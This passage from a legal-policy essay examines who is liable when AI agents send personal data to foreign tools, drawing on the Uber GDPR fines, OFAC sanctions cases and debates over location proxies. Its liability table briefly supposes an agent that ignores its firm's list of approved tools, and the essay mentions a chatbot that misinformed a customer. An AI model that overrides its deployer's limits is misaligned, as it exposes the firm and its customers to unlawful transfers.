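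The argument about drivers' phones is the hardest to dismiss. In the EDPB's example, a woman in Rome who types her address into a foreign shop's website makes no transfer. The Dutch authority admitted that none of the Board's examples covers a case like Uber's. It justified a broad reading of "exporter" by the drivers' lack of influence, since they could neither negotiate the terms nor work without uploading their documents. At one of Uber's European help centres, an employee might show a driver how to take the required photo and upload it from his own phone.

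A company that supplies an agent as a phone app could make Uber's argument, since the user's phone sends the data. The authority's reasoning would defeat that argument if the user has to accept the company's choice of servers and tools. The reasoning would be weaker for a user who installs an agent and connects tools she chose herself.

The fine was close to the minimum for a violation the authority considered highly serious. The legal maximum was 4% of Uber's worldwide turnover, or €1.369 billion. Under the Board's method, the starting amount for such cases is 20–100% of the maximum, or at least €274 million. Fortune (2024) reported that Alexandre Roure of the technology trade association CCIA called retroactive fines worrying and objected that the world's busiest internet route "could not simply be put on hold for three entire years" while governments negotiated.

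Uber was still appealing on 21 August 2026, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Uber to Appeal €290 Million GDPR Fine* explains that the appeal process can take up to four years and suspends the fine. The authority's broad reading of "exporter" is therefore not yet settled, and a court may narrow it.

### When the agent chose the tool

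No published decision appears to deal with an agent that picked an unlawful recipient on its own. But courts and legislators have been unsympathetic to the argument that software is to blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026 a California statute has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending a civil claim on the ground that the AI acted autonomously. The Spanish and British data protection authorities also hold organisations responsible for the agents they use.

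Among the organisations involved, the GDPR puts the main burden on the controller, which is usually the firm that deploys the agent. A processor is liable for damage if it breaks its own duties or departs from the controller's instructions, and it becomes a controller if it starts deciding what the data are used for. If several organisations are responsible for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares. The table applies these rules to the Munich firm and its translation tool, whose supplier is in India.

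| What went wrong | Who probably answers |
|---|---|
| The tool's published list named the Indian supplier, and nobody at the firm read it | The travel firm |
| The tool's operator concealed the supplier | The operator, and also the firm unless it can prove that it was in no way responsible |
| The agent's software ignored the firm's list of approved tools | The agent's provider for departing from instructions, and the firm towards its customer |
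| The agent's provider chose the tool for a consumer service that it runs itself | The provider, as controller |
| A customer's own agent, on her own laptop, found the tool | Perhaps nobody under the transfer rules, though the GDPR may still bind the tool's operator |

A firm that trusts a false statement by a tool's operator may avoid a fine because it wasn't negligent, but it would still have to stop the transfer. Its claim against the operator depends on the contract, and an agent that accepts a tool's standard terms may be accepting a limit on damages.

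US sanctions law makes less allowance for a supplier's part in a failure. TradeStation's internet providers had blocked its tests without telling it, but only TradeStation paid a penalty. BitPay's violations concerned people who were not its customers, a gap similar to that of a firm that checks a tool but not the tool's supplier. But OFAC's complaint rested on data BitPay already had, so the case doesn't establish a duty to investigate every party further down the chain. Sanctions law also forbids *causing* a violation, so a foreign operator that hides its location from an American customer can be liable too.

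The knowledge standard in the data security rule could leave nobody responsible. Suppose a US clinic's agent sends patients' letters to a tool owned by a Chinese company. The clinic knows what the letters contain but not who owns the tool. The agent's provider, which maintains the tool catalogue, may know the owner but not that the letters are going there. Neither knows enough to recognise a forbidden deal. The words "reasonably should have known" close part of this gap, because a clinic that sends thousands of medical letters to a company ought to ask who owns it. They work less well for a provider that offers thousands of tools and cannot see its customers' data.

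### The argument for a reasonable proxy

Firms often defend proxies with an argument along these lines:

1. Software cannot be certain where a person is, who owns a company or where a record came from.
2. The law does not require the impossible.
3. If certainty is impossible, the most the law can require is a reasonable proxy, applied consistently.
4. A firm that applies one has therefore complied, even when the proxy gives the wrong answer.

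The claim about certainty is true when an agent makes a call, but much less so in the week before, when a firm can read a supplier list, ask an operator who owns it or demand a certificate. BitPay already had better evidence in its files, obtained at no cost.

Whether evidence is worth buying depends on how often the firm will use it. If a lawyer's check of one tool costs €300 and agents call the tool 300 times a month, the check costs about 8 cents per call over a year. For a tool used only once, the same check costs far more than the €20 of staff time in the earlier example, so it is cheaper to refuse the call and do the job by hand. Some evidence can't be bought, since Chinese ownership databases may be closed to foreigners and a supplier's own suppliers may refuse to answer. Collecting evidence about people can also intrude on their privacy, as when GitHub asked wrongly flagged users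 for more documents.

The principle that nobody is bound to do the impossible goes back to Roman law, but it is of limited help to firms. EU law never requires a firm to be certain about a recipient. It forbids the transfer unless a legal ground exists, and a firm can always comply by not sending the data. When *Schrems II* removed the ground for many transfers in a day, the court offered no grace period. The Dutch authority responded similarly to Uber's claim that it had no realistic alternative to the clauses, noting that Uber had not applied to it for any other transfer instrument.

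Defenders of proxies can reply that legislators didn't want refusal. The GDPR's preamble calls data flows to and from other countries necessary for international trade. If doubt always meant refusal, almost all data sharing would stop, because there is a tiny chance that any recipient has an undisclosed foreign supplier. The General Court also held in *Bindl* that the mere risk of foreign access is not a transfer. So the principle has some force where the firm tried to find out the facts and was still in doubt, but none where it knew the facts and misread the law, as the Dutch authority says Uber did.

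A proxy can be applied consistently and still be wrong about the same people every time. Slack applied the same test to all users, and it caught people with family in Iran. A location lookup that places Fijian satellite users in America will do so at every login. EU law prohibits some neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Consistency is therefore a better defence against a claim of deliberate discrimination than against a claim of indirect discrimination.

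A wrong block can also be expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber another €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without properly informing them. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) reports that some of the drivers had come under suspicion because Uber's systems classified their routes as needless detours. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone, and requires a way to challenge them. A firm that closes a worker's account because his IP address looks foreign could face the same rule. Uber disputes the findings and says it will appeal.

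A proxy can also stop being reasonable without anyone deliberately changing it. TradeStation's login check was sensible until new software put a server between the phone and the check, so the argument must also assume that the firm keeps testing the proxy. With that premise, the argument succeeds almost completely under the data security rule, where reasonable ignorance means there is no violation. It can reduce the penalty under sanctions law, and it can protect a firm from a fine under the EU's transfer rules, although the transfer is still unlawful.

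### Three ways to settle the question

Some people would write this argument into law as a safe harbour that protects a firm from penalties for a recognised proxy's errors if the firm documents, tests and follows the proxy. The Russian communications ministry already does something similar by letting companies treat everyone in Russia as a citizen for the storage rule. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a milder example. It lets an exporter rely on contractual safeguards if, acting reasonably and proportionately, it considers that protection abroad won't be materially lower than at home. Roure's objection to retroactive fines also fits this approach, as does the network scientist Geoff Huston's view that country lookups are good enough for national rules.

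A safe harbour would make firms' costs predictable and give them a reason to keep records. It would also encourage them to use the cheapest approved proxy. The Justice Department refused to promise that relying on certificates would always be enough, and OFAC gives credit for good controls but not immunity. Both want firms to keep responding to what they learn, and a firm with a guaranteed defence has less reason to do so.

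Others want evidence for every step in the chain. Among regulators, the EDPB comes closest to this position, advising controllers to have the identity of every processor in the chain readily available. Ireland's regulator took a similar view when it fined TikTok for failing to verify the protection of users' data in China. Among campaigners, noyb's founder brought the cases that made data exporters assess foreign law, and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme raised the missing safeguards in Uber's case.

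This position fits the text of the GDPR best, and it puts the work on the parties that profit from the transfer. It would be hard on small firms, which can't make a large provider answer questions, and it would largely stop agents from using tools they have just discovered. Even good evidence can be wrong, as when TikTok gave a mistaken account of its own servers.

Others would base the rules on protection and control instead of geography. The legal scholar W. Kuan Hon argued in *Data Localization Laws and Policy* (2017) that the EU should focus on who can access readable data rather than where the data are stored. Canada's federal privacy law holds a company responsible for personal information it passes to a processor, whether in Canada or abroad. In 2019 Canada's privacy commissioner proposed requiring consent for transfers abroad, then dropped the idea after consulting companies and the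 public. Uber similarly argued that the GDPR already protected its drivers' data in San Francisco.

Rules based on control would spare firms many location errors, because a misread IP address would no longer decide the outcome. Encryption with the customer's own keys would count for more than a region setting. But the Dutch authority's answer to Uber applies here too: a European regulator can order an American company to protect data, but has little means of making it obey. Control is also no easier for software to observe than location. An agent can't tell from a tool's address whether an engineer in another country can open the file, or whether a shareholder with 49% appoints the board.
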